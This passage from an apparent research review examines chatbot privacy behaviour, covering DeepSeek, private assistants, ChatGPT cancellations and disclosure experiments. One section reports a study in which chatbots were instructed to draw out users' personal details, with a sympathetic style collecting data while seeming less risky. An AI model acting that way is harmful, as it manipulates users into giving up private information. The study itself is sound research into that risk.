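DuckDuckGo recommends its own private chatbot service, Duck.ai, alongside the results, so it benefits if readers find them alarming. It recruited people from an online panel with quotas for age, gender and region, but did not weight the answers to correct for other differences, such as education. If the panel attracts unusually keen internet users, the 32% may be too high. The question is also broad enough that a woman who tells ChatGPT and her husband about a miscarriage, but not her colleagues, might count as having told a chatbot a secret.

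Pew's random sample gives some reason to think the figure isn't wildly wrong. In that sample, 35% of chatbot users had sought health information that they were uncomfortable talking about. Seeking information is different from disclosing a secret, but the reluctance to speak to another person is similar.

Suppose a man thinks he drinks too much. If he tells his wife, she may be hurt, and he will see her reaction every day. If he tells a chatbot instead, he keeps it private from everyone he knows, but the company now has a written account of his drinking, probably linked to his email address.

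Someone who cares intensely about privacy may, for that very reason, confide in a chatbot rather than a friend. Someone who trusts her friends and distrusts technology companies may reasonably do the opposite. Both could tell a pollster that privacy matters a great deal to them, but a researcher who counted only disclosures to chatbots would label the chatbot user inconsistent.

A man who tells a chatbot about a problem he is hiding from his wife depends partly on the company to keep it from other people over time. A court can demand the record, a hacker can steal it, or he can publish it by mistake, as happened on Meta AI's public feed. His wife might also open the app on a shared tablet. Only 25% of the people DuckDuckGo surveyed knew that courts or police can obtain AI chats by subpoena, a legal order to hand over evidence. In a divorce, his wife could get the conversation that way. The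 chance may be small, but it lasts as long as the record does. If he had told his wife himself, she would have known only what he chose to tell her.

The distinction explains much of the disclosure in this section, but it doesn't fully resolve the contradiction. KFF asked specifically about medical information given to AI tools, so the 65% of uploaders who were concerned were worried about what they had done themselves, not about their spouses or neighbours. If they understood the risk but wanted the explanation more, they made a trade-off, and a person can consistently take a risk and still regret having to take it. If they believed, like a third of the interviewees, that the law protected a chat as it protects a therapy session, they misjudged the risk.

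People have less excuse for leaving protective settings alone. Turning off training on their conversations doesn't affect the chatbot's answers, so neither an urgent illness nor the wish to avoid a friend's judgement explains why someone who would feel better with the setting off has left it on. Some people don't know about the setting, and others leave it on out of resignation. The interviewees feared employers, insurers and hackers. Deleting old conversations and leaving out names would protect them from these threats better than turning off training would, and about half of them were already disguising or withholding something.

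## DeepSeek, private assistants and the choice to stay or leave

Users who distrust the company behind their assistant can switch to another or run one on their own computer. Large moves between assistants are rare, though, and the best-known one seemed to be toward less privacy. In January 2025, millions of people downloaded DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot that regulators soon warned them against using.

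### DeepSeek's first weeks

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its free chatbot app around 10 January 2025. The app reached first place in Apple's App Store on 26 January and had 16 million downloads in its first 18 days, according to Gulf News' *DeepSeek app holds top global spot in downloads, led by India*. ChatGPT's app had about 9 million in its first 18 days.

DeepSeek stated in its privacy policy that it stored users' data in China, where the authorities have broad powers to demand information from companies. On 28 January, the Italian Data Protection Authority asked DeepSeek what data it collected, why, and whether it stored it on Chinese servers (*AI*, 2025). The next day the app, then at the top of the Italian download chart, disappeared from Apple's and Google's stores in Italy. The head of the authority told ANSA (2025) he did not know whether his office had caused this.

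On 30 January, the Italian Data Protection Authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. The company had replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this answer wholly insufficient.

People downloaded DeepSeek's app 16 million times in its first 18 days, and Italy's regulator sent its questions near the end of that period. Most of those downloads are therefore not evidence that people ignored a regulator's warning, though anyone could have read the privacy policy.

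### What happened in South Korea after the warnings

South Korea has better figures on what people did next. The Asia Business Daily's *With Government and Companies Spreading 'Deepfake Alert'... User Numbers Plummet* gives daily estimates from the app tracker IGAWorks.

| | 28 January 2025 | 4 February 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek daily users | 191,556 | 74,688 | −61% |
| DeepSeek new installations | 171,257 | 20,452 | −88% |
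| ChatGPT daily users | 605,574 | 739,957 | +22% |
| ChatGPT new installations | 30,971 | 26,985 | −13% |

The newspaper attributes DeepSeek's fall to warnings from government bodies and companies. If that is right, more than 100,000 people acted on a privacy warning within a week, which would be a counterexample to the privacy paradox.

The installation figures suggest that many of the users DeepSeek lost had only been trying it out. If everyone who installed the app on 28 January also opened it that day, about nine in ten of that day's users were new. Many people who try a much-discussed app never open it again, so the number of users would have dropped sharply even if nobody had warned them. Most of the ministries that blocked DeepSeek did so on 5 and 6 February, after the fall.

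The timing also matters, because 28 January fell in the Lunar New Year holiday, when people had time to try a new app and less reason to use ChatGPT for work. By 4 February they were back at work.

South Korea's regulator then halted new downloads of DeepSeek, and the app was missing from Apple's Korean store on 17 February. People who already had it could keep using it, but the regulator advised them not to enter personal information, according to Fortune (2025). The text those users entered before and after that advice would be much better evidence than download counts, but only DeepSeek has it.

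The Asia Business Daily's *"Untrustworthy DeepSeek" Ban Spreads... "Trust Only ChatGPT" Gains Reflective Benefits* reports that ChatGPT's daily users rose from 760,766 on 16 February to 829,459 the next day, and treats this as a benefit of the halt. But 16 February was a Sunday, so the rise may partly reflect higher weekday use. ChatGPT had also been growing before the warnings, from around 1.5 million weekly users at the turn of the year to 1.8 million in the week when DeepSeek was at its peak.

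China offers a rough comparison, because its government was not warning people off the app. DeepSeek's average monthly downloads there fell by 72% from one quarter to the next, while its monthly active users fell by 9% (Tech Edition, 2025). Downloads of a suddenly popular app evidently fall sharply even without government warnings. The warnings in South Korea may have driven away some regular users, but these figures don't separate that loss from other causes.

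### Price, quality and curiosity

DeepSeek was famous for being cheap, but its price mattered more to businesses than to people at home. *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026) points out that Chinese models cost between a sixth and a quarter as much as American ones, yet most users never notice because they use free versions of both.

They could more easily notice a difference in quality. DeepSeek gave everyone a model that worked through a problem step by step before answering, while OpenAI at the time reserved such models for paying customers. On 31 January, OpenAI gave its free users a similar model. This removed one reason to choose DeepSeek in the same week that its use was falling in South Korea.

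Wang and Siler-Evans tracked visits to the main AI websites. The share going to Chinese models rose from 3% to 13% in two months, mostly because of DeepSeek, while visits to American sites kept growing. Many people seem to have added DeepSeek to the assistants they already used. By August 2025, American models had about 93% of visits.

Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) shows where DeepSeek lasted. DeepSeek's estimated market share was 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia, but low in Europe and North America. Microsoft competes with DeepSeek and derives such estimates from data its own products collect, so the exact shares are somewhat uncertain. The pattern across countries is plausible, because American companies restrict or don't offer their services in several of the countries where DeepSeek's share was high. DeepSeek was also the default chatbot on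 some phones from Huawei and other Chinese makers, according to Republic World (2026).

If someone in Havana can't open ChatGPT, her use of DeepSeek reveals very little about her attitude to privacy. Low use of DeepSeek in Europe doesn't prove that Europeans were worried about privacy, either. Use is also low in South Korea and Israel, and Microsoft attributes this to the products people there already had.

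Americans who tried DeepSeek out of curiosity may have seen little difference between a company in China and one in California. In a vignette experiment by Tran and colleagues, placing the recipient of a user's chats in China had no significant effect on participants' concern. Users who already assume that strangers can read their chats may not care much which country's law applies to a server, though regulators do.

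### When Italy blocked ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, the same Italian authority had ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. It cited a recent data leak, the lack of a legal basis for training on personal data, and the absence of any check on users' ages. In response, OpenAI blocked Italians from using ChatGPT for about four weeks.

The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries, using records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The Italian programmers' output fell by about half over the first two working days and then recovered. Meanwhile, Italians searched more for tools that get round internet blocks and made more use of Tor, a network that hides users' locations.

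The fall in output is less certain than the search for workarounds. In a later analysis of more than 36,000 programmers, Kreitmeir and Raschky found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more without ChatGPT, while experienced programmers became less productive at routine tasks. Search data also don't show how many people regained access to ChatGPT.

Those who got back in wanted ChatGPT enough to work around the block. They may still have cared about privacy, since the regulator had made the decision for them and there were few alternatives in April 2023. Their workaround, though, did not address the regulator's complaint. A tool that makes a user appear to be in France hides her location, but OpenAI still receives her messages.

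When OpenAI reopened ChatGPT in Italy, it added a form that let Europeans object to their data being used for training, and it asked Italian users to confirm their age. Italians probably couldn't have won these changes by leaving individually. A worried user might therefore reasonably support a block as a voter while still getting around it to use the service.

### Assistants sold as private

Users worried about privacy can now use DuckDuckGo's Duck.ai, Lumo from the Swiss email company Proton, or Confer from Moxie Marlinspike, who created the encrypted messenger Signal. They can also run a model on their own computers. The prices below for Lumo and Confer date from soon after their launches, in July 2025 and the following winter respectively.

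| Option | How it protects a chat | Whom she still has to trust | Price per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duck.ai | Passes messages to other companies' models without her internet address, and needs no account | The model's operator, which sees the text and has agreed not to train on it | Free for basic models |
| Lumo | Uses open models on servers Proton controls, and encrypts saved chats with a key only she can use | Proton, whose servers have to read a message to answer it | Free with limits, or $12.99 |
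| Confer | Encrypts messages until they reach a sealed area of a server's processor | The processor's maker, and the people who inspect the software | Free for 20 messages a day, or $35 |
| A model at home | Sends nothing to any company | Anyone who can use or break into her computer | Nothing, if her computer is powerful enough |

If the woman with the hospital letter pastes it into Duck.ai, the company running the model can't see who sent it but can still read her name at the top of the letter. She gets most of the benefit only if she also removes the details that identify her.

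Lumo protects the letter well once it is in her history, because Proton can't decrypt what it has stored. A thief or a court would get only encrypted text. But the server has to hold the letter in readable form while the model processes her question, and she depends on Proton's promise not to log it.

Confer is meant to replace that promise with something a user's device can check. The server's processor has a sealed area that even the server's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The processor signs a fingerprint of the software running there, and the user's device compares it with the fingerprint of the published code. If they match, the device encrypts the letter so that only that software can open it. The design still depends on the chip, and security researchers have repeatedly found ways into such areas. Very few users could judge any of this themselves, so most would be trusting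 experts.

Running a model at home offers the strongest protection against companies, and DeepSeek is a good source of one. It published the weights of its main model under a licence that lets anyone run it, so even a person who would never use DeepSeek's app can use the model without sending any data to China. The full version has 671 billion weights, which is far too large for a home computer, so she would need one of the smaller versions, which make more mistakes.

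Even a small model needs a decent computer. *AI is from the devil* (Zufferey, Gaballah and colleagues, 2025) suggests that 2 GB of memory and 5 GB of storage are enough, and names Llama 3.1 8B as a suitable model. The memory figure looks too low, because the model's 8 billion weights fill about 4 GB even when compressed to half a byte each, and the computer has to keep them in memory to answer at a reasonable speed. Installing the software is no longer difficult, but users have to know that it exists and choose a model their computer can run.

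### How few people pay for any assistant

There are few reliable figures on how many people use these private services. Payment data suggest that the paid versions compete for a very small group of customers.

About 2% of American households pay for an AI subscription, according to PNC Bank data in CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions*. Most of them pay $20 a month. By comparison, PNC found that 5% of households spend money on sports betting apps. Bowley and Wadford (2026) report in *Not quite mAInstream* that around 3% of Bank of America's household customers pay for an AI subscription.

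Surveys give a much higher number. Parks Associates found that 22% of consumers in American homes with internet access said they used a paid AI tool in the second quarter of 2026, though it notes that some of them have access through an employer. Bank data may also miss subscriptions that people buy through Apple or Google, because the card statement then names the app store. The true share of households that pay probably lies between the bank and survey figures, and by either measure most chatbot users pay nothing.

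This makes low sales of a private plan hard to interpret. Someone who won't pay $12.99 for Lumo may not want to pay for any chatbot. Confer costs $35, which is $15 above the usual price of a plan. That difference is close to the value participants in Zou's survey placed on avoiding both human review and training, about $14, though they did not have to pay it.

PNC also calls subscriptions "stickier", with an average length of seven months. But the number of paying households had grown by about 155% in a year, so at least six in ten of them were not paying a year earlier. With so many newcomers, we might expect an average of seven months whether or not subscribers tend to stay.

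### People who run their own models

Zufferey and colleagues found that people who run a model at home do not guard their privacy closely, though the trouble they take might suggest otherwise. The researchers surveyed 422 people, including 138 who used only online services such as ChatGPT and 122 who used online services and said they also ran a local model. They told the second group to leave the local model out of their answers about sharing.

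| | Online services only | Online services and a local model |
|---|---|---|
| Use online services at least daily | 42% | over 70% |
| Use them for emotional support | 12% | 40% |
| Have shared something about their mental health | 46% | 80% |
| Have shared something about their religion | 38% | 71% |
| Have shared account credentials | 8% | 17% |

The figures cover only what people shared with companies such as OpenAI, and owning a local model gives nobody more control over OpenAI's servers. The figures therefore don't fit well with the explanation that people share more because they control their data and feel safer. A feeling of competence from using a local model might carry over to these companies' assistants, but Zufferey and colleagues did not measure it. They also excluded chats with local models, so their survey can't show whether people confide more in a machine they control.

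Heavy use is a better explanation. People who run local models tend to be enthusiasts, and someone who uses chatbots every day for life coaching and emotional support has more chances to mention her mental health than someone who asks for a recipe twice a month. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how much they worried about companies having any kind of data, which also suggests that the difference comes from what they use chatbots for. To test this, a researcher could compare members of the two groups who use online services equally often and for the same purposes.

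Also, some of the local users were probably not running local models. Zufferey and colleagues first screened 1,993 people, and 36% of those who used online services said they also had a local model. Among South African respondents, 60% said they used both and another 15% said they used only a local one. That combined 75% seems implausibly high for a general panel. Some may have meant an app installed on their phone. The researchers did not ask which model or software people used, so they could not check.

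Privacy was also only one reason for using a local model. Of those who used both kinds, 50% ticked privacy and 59% ticked availability. Across 21 countries, local use was more common where internet connections were slower (a correlation of −0.62). For many of these people, then, a local model was a backup for when the connection failed, so using one doesn't contradict their openness with ChatGPT.

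### What makes leaving hard

Many people didn't choose the assistant they have. Google builds Gemini into Android phones and Gmail, Microsoft builds Copilot into Windows and Office, and Meta has put its assistant into WhatsApp, where users can ignore the button but can't remove it. PYMNTS (2026) found that 37% of people who used AI on their phones had used Google Assistant, and attributed this to its place on the phone more than to preference. Google planned to replace it with Gemini, which would give those users another assistant they hadn't chosen.

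A person can download Lumo and still have Gemini in her inbox. To avoid it, she may have to turn off features she likes or move to another email provider, and her friends' assistants may still process the messages they send her. At work, her employer usually decides which assistant she can use. Some employers restrict assistants to protect data, as South Korean ministries did when they blocked DeepSeek on their computers. But an employee whose company has bought Copilot can't move her work to Confer just because she prefers its encryption.

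Memory makes an assistant harder to leave the longer someone uses it. In the interviews about memory features in China, Zhang and colleagues found that people valued not having to repeat themselves. One liked returning to a large assignment without entering everything again. Another imagined an assistant that knew him and gave him "a sense of closeness", and this wish for companionship often outweighed worries about privacy.

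If a woman has used ChatGPT for two years, it may have saved her diagnosis, her medicines and the names of her children. A new assistant won't have this information, and if she explains it all again, a second company will have it too. If she doubts that the first company deletes anything, leaving protects only what she hasn't yet told it. One participant could delete a memory from the app but remained "skeptical whether it will be deleted from their database".

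Memory doesn't keep everyone with the same assistant. One of the 18 participants rejected it because they wanted every task kept separate, and another habitually started over because the chatbot kept returning to an outdated instruction. Such people may even find an assistant with no record of them attractive. Most participants were students in their twenties, and Zhang and colleagues asked them about memory rather than switching assistants, so the interviews give reasons why someone might stay but don't measure how many people do.

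Companies that want to attract a rival's customers have a reason to make switching easier. In March 2026, Anthropic promoted a simple way to bring memories to Claude. Users ask their old chatbot to write out the information it has stored about them, then paste the result into Claude.

### The ChatGPT cancellations of 2026

Anthropic's offer came as many people were looking to leave ChatGPT. At the end of February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified work. Anthropic had just lost its government business after refusing to drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Calls to cancel ChatGPT spread quickly online.

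The analytics company Sensor Tower estimated that Americans uninstalled the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on 28 February as the day before. Claude's share of daily users among the seven leading chatbot apps rose from about 4% in February to 10% in March, according to Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026). ChatGPT's share fell to 38.7%, from almost 52% six months earlier.

These figures don't count cancelled subscriptions, since someone who removes an app may keep her account, and a paying customer may cancel and go on using the free version. ChatGPT's share had also fallen in each of the three months before March, so much of the decline from 52% had other causes. Downloads of ChatGPT rose by 8% in March. Claude's gain is harder to attribute to other causes, because its daily users grew by 167% in a single month.

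The app data doesn't record people's reasons for staying or leaving. Privacy was part of the argument, because mass surveillance was one of the two uses Anthropic had refused to allow. But the agreement concerned what the government could do with OpenAI's models, and people could object to it without fearing for their own chats. Some were angry about weapons, and others about politics. An organised boycott called QuitGPT had begun weeks earlier, partly over a large donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a group supporting Donald Trump.

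Moving from ChatGPT to Claude would have done little for someone mainly worried about what happened to her messages, because both train on personal users' chats unless they opt out. Merely deleting the ChatGPT app would have done nothing, since OpenAI keeps her old chats until she deletes them or her account. The episode is therefore weak evidence about privacy. It is better evidence that switching is not prohibitively hard, because many people started using another assistant within weeks once they had a reason they cared about and a rival they considered just as good.

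### Resignation, or a service worth the risk

One possible reason privacy itself hasn't caused such a wave is that people don't believe leaving would help. The communication scholars Nora Draper and Joseph Turow described this attitude, which they call digital resignation, in a 2019 article. Resigned people want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to. Draper and Turow consider this a reasonable response and argue that companies encourage it, for example with soothing but vague language and policies full of jargon.

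Their idea grew out of a 2015 survey of 1,506 American internet users, which they conducted with Michael Hennessy. In the survey, 84% wanted control over what marketers could learn about them online, and 65% had come to accept that they had little. They counted the 58% who agreed with both statements as resigned, though about 55% would have agreed with both even if the two answers were unrelated. The survey didn't test whether resigned people would act if they had an effective way to do so.

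*The privacy paradox of LLMs* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combined 20 interviews with a survey of 204 people. The researchers also attacked popular models and extracted email addresses and phone numbers with high success rates. Participants were strongly concerned about such leaks but kept using the models. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the models' usefulness and report that people often showed privacy cynicism, another name for resignation.

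Continuing to use ChatGPT looks less paradoxical given the particular danger in this study. If a model learned a user's phone number from a public web page, as it may have, she would lose a useful tool by giving up ChatGPT and be just as exposed as before. Her cynicism about leaving would then be correct, and it is misleading to treat her continued use as a sign that she doesn't mind.

The opposing explanation is that people stay because the service is worth the risk to them. Several findings fit it. Users in the survey by Zufferey and colleagues were less worried than non-users about giving companies their health data. Programmers in Italy looked for a way back to ChatGPT within days. When users in the same survey were asked what would make them stop, 14% wrote that nothing would, though that answer could reflect either resignation or liking the product.

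In answer to that same question, 53% of 258 users gave a reason related to privacy. Many earlier questions about privacy may have put the subject in their minds, so the figure may overstate how many are ready to leave. Some said they would quit if the company stored their personal data, which companies already do by default. Those users may not know that their condition for leaving has been met, and they appear neither resigned to the bargain nor content with it.

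Asking people why they stay won't separate the explanations, because someone can say both "there's no point" and "it's too useful", and both may be true. An experiment could separate them by offering ChatGPT users a free private assistant, transferring their saved memories to it, and randomly assigning which version each person gets.

| Private assistant on offer | If most people stay out of resignation | If most people stay because ChatGPT is worth it |
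|---|---|---|
| Slightly worse answers, with an ordinary privacy promise | Few switch | Few switch |
| Slightly worse answers, with protection they have watched an expert test | Many switch | Few switch |
| Equally good answers, with an ordinary privacy promise | Few switch | Many switch |

The second version works only if the demonstration convinces people, so the researchers would have to ask participants whether they believed it. They would also have to count how many were still using the new assistant some months later, because early users may not stay. On DeepSeek's busiest day in South Korea, most of its users may have been newcomers, and a week later the number of users had fallen by more than half.

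## Experiments that changed how much people disclose

People may tell the same assistant more or less if its design changes. Researchers can test this by randomly assigning people to different designs.

### Chatbots built to draw people out

In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) tested 12 chatbots on 502 people recruited through Prolific. Each person talked to one randomly assigned chatbot about any subject they liked, thinking the study was about their experience of using it. Afterwards, the researchers explained the study's real purpose and let people withdraw their data.

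The chatbots combined three freely available AI models with four sets of instructions. One set produced an ordinary chatbot. The other three told the model to seek personal information by simply asking for it, by helping with the user's request before asking, or by asking in a sympathetic and reassuring way. A program then counted the personal details in each conversation, such as age, hobbies, health conditions and income.

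The researchers also asked participants whether they had given false details and compared some of their answers with Prolific's records. They confirmed 40 cases of false details.

| Chatbot's approach | Personal details disclosed | Confirmed cases of false details | How participants rated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Close to none | 3 | Low risk |
| Asks outright | Most | 16 | Riskier and less trustworthy than the ordinary and sympathetic ones |
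| Helps, then asks | About as many as when asked outright | 17 | Riskier than the ordinary and sympathetic ones |
| Asks sympathetically | Fewer than the two above, but far more than the ordinary one | 4 | As trustworthy as the ordinary one |

When participants were ranked by how much they disclosed, the instructions accounted for about 44% of the variation in rank, by a standard measure of effect size. In the meta-analysis by Baruh and colleagues, privacy concern accounted for under 2% of the variation in information sharing.

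Much of that contrast probably comes from whether the chatbots asked at all. In about 85% of conversations, the ordinary chatbots rarely asked for personal information, and few people mention their nationality unprompted. Comparing the three inquisitive approaches is more informative because those chatbots asked about equally often. The sympathetic one collected fewer details than the two blunter ones, but also far fewer false ones, and more of its details were probably true.

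Participants' sense of risk did not match the actual risk. They rated the sympathetic chatbot as significantly less risky than the blunt ones, even though it was designed to collect the same information and the same university stored every conversation. One participant felt "interrogated" by a chatbot that asked directly. Another compared the sympathetic one to a friend on a messaging app, though a few people found its warmth artificial.

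People also disclosed significantly more to the largest of the three AI models than to the two smaller ones, partly because it asked several questions at once. They noticed that it asked for too much, but did not rate it as riskier or less trustworthy.

### Why disclosure is not a settled preference

After the conversations, Zhan and colleagues gave participants a standard questionnaire about general privacy concern and found no significant differences between the four groups, even though the groups had disclosed very different amounts. The groups differed only in the instructions that the researchers had given the model, so those instructions, rather than greater concern about privacy, explain why users of the ordinary chatbot disclosed less than the others.

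People may well have been weighing benefits against risks, as the privacy calculus holds, and a sympathetic listener could be worth telling more. But the chatbot's sympathetic tone also made it seem less risky when it wasn't, so their disclosures don't show what they would accept if they understood what the chatbot was doing.

The experiment is a weaker test of whether benefits drive disclosure. People did not disclose most to the chatbot that helped before asking, although the researchers had expected them to. But more than half of the chatbots told simply to ask also helped first, so the two groups had similar experiences.

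Zhan and colleagues see a form of the privacy paradox in people who thought a chatbot was asking for too much but answered anyway. But some of them protected themselves by giving a false name or a vague answer such as "from a small city". As with the chat logs, a simple count of disclosures would not show this caution.

The researchers also gave 50 other people an optional form that offered a more personalised chatbot in return for personal details. Only 12 filled in any of it, and four of those gave false information. More than 90% of people disclosed something to the two inquisitive chatbots chosen for comparison. However, the form had a skip button, which the chats lacked. Ive and colleagues found a much smaller gap when they asked the same people similar questions in a chat and on a form, so the way the chatbots pursued answers probably mattered more than the chat format.

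Each participant in the main experiment received $4 for a single conversation. Some may have relaxed because a university was running the experiment. That could have raised disclosure in every group, but it can't easily explain why the groups differed.

### A warning at the moment of sending

Design can also help people disclose less. Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), in *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents*, built an imitation of ChatGPT with an added privacy panel. The panel appeared beside the chat when a user tried to send a message containing a name, email address, phone number, street address, date of birth or social security number. The user could replace each detail with a label or an invented detail, and could make some details less specific. The panel also had shortcuts to the settings for training and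 memory. Users could ignore the panel and send the message unchanged.

Ten computer science students used the imitation ChatGPT twice, first without the panel and then with it. They summarised emails, searched contracts and drafted messages, using documents the researchers had filled with invented personal details. A companion paper on the same students, *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, describes what they did.

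Without the panel, eight of the ten students showed no sign of protecting their privacy. One left out some details at first but soon stopped doing so, and one barely used the chatbot. Nobody opened the privacy settings. With the panel, three students masked everything it flagged, five masked some of it and two masked nothing. Seven of the eight who had shown no caution in the first session masked something in the second.

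The shortcuts had a weaker effect. Four students opted out of training, a much larger share than the 7% in the UK survey by Malki and colleagues, but five left it on. One of the five had said she would opt out, but changed her mind after reading ChatGPT's description of the setting. One of the four who opted out then stopped masking details because he trusted the company's promise not to train on them.

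The panel was designed to miss some kinds of information, such as bank account numbers. Only one student looked for details it had not flagged. Four others noticed such details, or suspected they were there, and did nothing.

The students described some problems with masking, though the researchers did not score whether it made the chatbot's answers less useful. Swapping in invented names gave everyone in a document the same name, so the chatbot couldn't tell people apart. One student didn't want to correct false names in the answer afterwards. Others kept details they thought the chatbot needed, such as names in a summary of emails. Two found the repeated interruptions tedious.

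Hadi Nezhad and colleagues tested what students remembered by asking them, at least a week before the first session and again at least a week after the last, how they could protect sensitive information in ChatGPT.

| Protective step | Students who named it before | Students who named it after |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out whole passages | 10 | 4 |
| Masking individual details | 3 | 10 |
| Opting out of training | 2 | 1 |
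| Turning off memory | 0 | 2 |

All ten remembered that they could mask individual details, which most had practised. Four had opted out of training, but only one of them mentioned this afterwards. One student reported checking prompts more carefully since the study. The researchers did not observe anyone's later behaviour, so it is unknown whether the students kept masking details without the panel.

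In the first session, all the students could name a way to protect sensitive information, but most then pasted in nearly everything, even though questions about the subject in the earlier survey might have put them on their guard. Hadi Nezhad and colleagues point out that this looks like a clear case of the privacy paradox. However, the researchers had made up the social security numbers in the documents, so the students had no need to protect them. Although the students were asked to treat the details as real, and some seemed to, their carelessness with a stranger's fictional lease is weak evidence that they would be careless with their own.

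Everyone used the panel in the second session, so some of the change may have come from practice or from realising what the study was about. A comparison group that did both sessions without the panel would have shown how much.

### Rescriber and the cost of hiding details

*Rescriber* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a browser extension that does a similar job in the real ChatGPT. When the user stops typing, an AI model highlights personal details in the message. The user can replace a detail with a placeholder or have the model rewrite it more generally, so that a home address in New York becomes "near Central Park". When ChatGPT's answer contains a placeholder, the extension shows the user the original detail instead. With this extension, the woman with the hospital letter could read an explanation that included her name without sending her name to ChatGPT.

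The researchers compared two versions of the extension. One used Llama 3 8B, a model small enough to run on a good home computer. The other used GPT-4o, which ran on OpenAI's servers, so the extension had to send a message to OpenAI to work out what to hide from the company. In a test on 240 sample texts, GPT-4o found 88% of the personal details and Llama 3 8B found 63%.

Twelve ChatGPT users tried both versions in recorded interviews, on an example from the researchers and on a message of their own. They were satisfied with ChatGPT's answer in 84% of attempts. In those attempts, they hid an average of 30 details in a data table the researchers supplied, but only 1.3 in their own messages. Many participants were uncomfortable showing the researchers their most private conversations and brought less private ones, which had less to hide.

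To measure how much the edits reduced usefulness, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o compare ChatGPT's answers to the original and edited messages. On a five-point scale where 3 meant equally good, the content of answers to the edited messages averaged 2.7 to 2.9 for most tasks. For data analysis it averaged 2.4, probably because a table full of placeholders is hard to interpret. These scores cover only the attempts that satisfied participants, so they leave out the cases where hiding details harmed the answers most.

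People can also overestimate how much leaving out personal information will worsen an answer. One participant removed health information from her message, expecting a less thorough answer, but found little difference. If others make the same mistake, they may be disclosing details they could have left out and still received a similar answer.

Participants rated the two versions about equally, although they hid roughly twice as many details with the large model. They could see what the extension had caught but not what it had missed. The researchers worry that people will get a false sense of privacy and type more freely because they assume the extension will find everything. Users who spot a mistake may lose confidence in it altogether, as one man did when it failed to flag something he had expected it to catch.

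The study can't show whether Rescriber changes habits. Each person used it in a single interview, on a researcher's computer and account, and nobody followed up later. After an earlier version flagged a type of therapist, one participant hid that detail in the next test even though the later version hadn't flagged it. But another disliked having to stop and review each message, because his instinct was to type and press enter.

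### How a message can reveal a job without naming it

Both tools look mainly for details a user has stated. A model can also infer details the user hasn't stated, as Zaman and Garimella showed with gender and country. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can tell when this is possible. They showed 240 US adults short texts from a collection of artificial online comments. Each text allowed a model to infer a fact about its author, such as age, income or place of birth. Participants rated how likely a model was to infer each of eight such facts.

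In one of these texts, the writer says that turning 30 was fine and that, if anything, people "respected me driving them around more". The text contains no name, address or employer, but the model inferred that the writer was a taxi driver.

Made-up numbers can show how a guess like this works. Suppose that one adult in 200 drives passengers for a living, and that such a driver is 50 times as likely as anyone else to write that sentence. Before reading it, the odds that the writer is a driver are 1 to 199. After reading it, they are 50 to 199, a probability of about 20%. If the same person later asks about parking fees at the airport, and drivers are 20 times as likely to ask that, the odds become 1,000 to 199, a probability of about 83%. The writer never mentions their job, and neither message alone would be enough to infer it.

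This is a problem for the students and Rescriber users who hid one or two details and shared the rest. Hiding those details protects them from someone who needs a name, but the remaining details can still add up to a profile, especially if the assistant remembers earlier conversations.

Participants in Wang and colleagues' study identified the fact in question 48% of the time, slightly better than the 40% expected from guessing. They did best with location (67%) and worst with occupation (21%). Frequent chatbot users did no better than others.

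The result for occupation may understate participants' skill. When the model could infer someone's job, participants most often chose age instead, which counted as an error. But the taxi driver's text mentions turning 30, so anyone who chose age there had read it correctly and only missed the less obvious clue.

Wang and colleagues then told participants what the model had inferred and asked them to rewrite the text to prevent that inference. Only 28% of the rewrites worked. ChatGPT, given the same information, succeeded 50% of the time, though a user who asks it for help has already shown it the original text. Rescriber, which was not built to prevent such inferences, succeeded in at most 24% of the texts in which it found anything to hide.

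One participant changed the taxi driver's sentence to say that people took him more seriously "when I gave them rides", which still hinted at his job. ChatGPT wrote instead that people respected him more "when interacting with them". This removed the clue, but also what the sentence was about. That might not matter in small talk, but a driver who wants advice about difficult passengers has to mention them.

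ChatGPT did worse on a comment about a ghost in the Residenz, a palace in Munich. It deleted the names of the city and the palace but kept the mentions of an executed monarch and ornate halls, and the model could still infer Munich. A participant's version described a "local ghost story spot" haunted by an executed man, which was vague enough to hide the city.

In a sample of the rewrites, participants most often rephrased the text, but this was the least effective method. Making a clue more general or ambiguous worked better. The researchers chose similar numbers of successful and failed rewrites, so the sample can show which methods work better but overstates how often each one works.

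The texts were artificial and about other people, which may have made participants less careful. But the researchers also made the task easier by telling participants exactly which fact to hide, whereas someone writing to a chatbot has to notice the risk first.

### The reverse privacy paradox

Zhang and colleagues interviewed 19 chatbot users in 2023. Fourteen had not heard that they could opt out of training. Once they knew, many wanted to, including some who weren't worried about anything they had shared. One said she "would just want the peace of mind". The researchers suggested that some of what they saw "may be explained as" a reverse privacy paradox, a term from a 2023 paper by Jessica Colnago, Lorrie Cranor and Alessandro Acquisti for when people seem to disregard privacy but still try to protect it.

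Zhang and colleagues also argued that ChatGPT's design obstructed such people. At the time, opting out in the settings turned off chat history. A separate form let users opt out and keep their history, but none of the interviewees found it on their own. The paper doesn't go this far, but these observations suggest that users who seem careless will protect themselves if protection is visible and easy.

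The best support for this broader idea comes from the privacy panel, which seven of eight apparently careless students used. One said he normally wouldn't mask anything but did so because it took only a click. Even if those eight had been a random sample of users, the true share could be between about 47% and nearly 100%. They were also computer science students who knew a researcher was recording their screens.

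The Rescriber study can't test the idea because Zhou and colleagues recruited only people with privacy concerns, and 11 of the 12 participants already tried to limit what they told ChatGPT. Their enthusiasm shows that people who worry about privacy like help protecting it, which is much less surprising.

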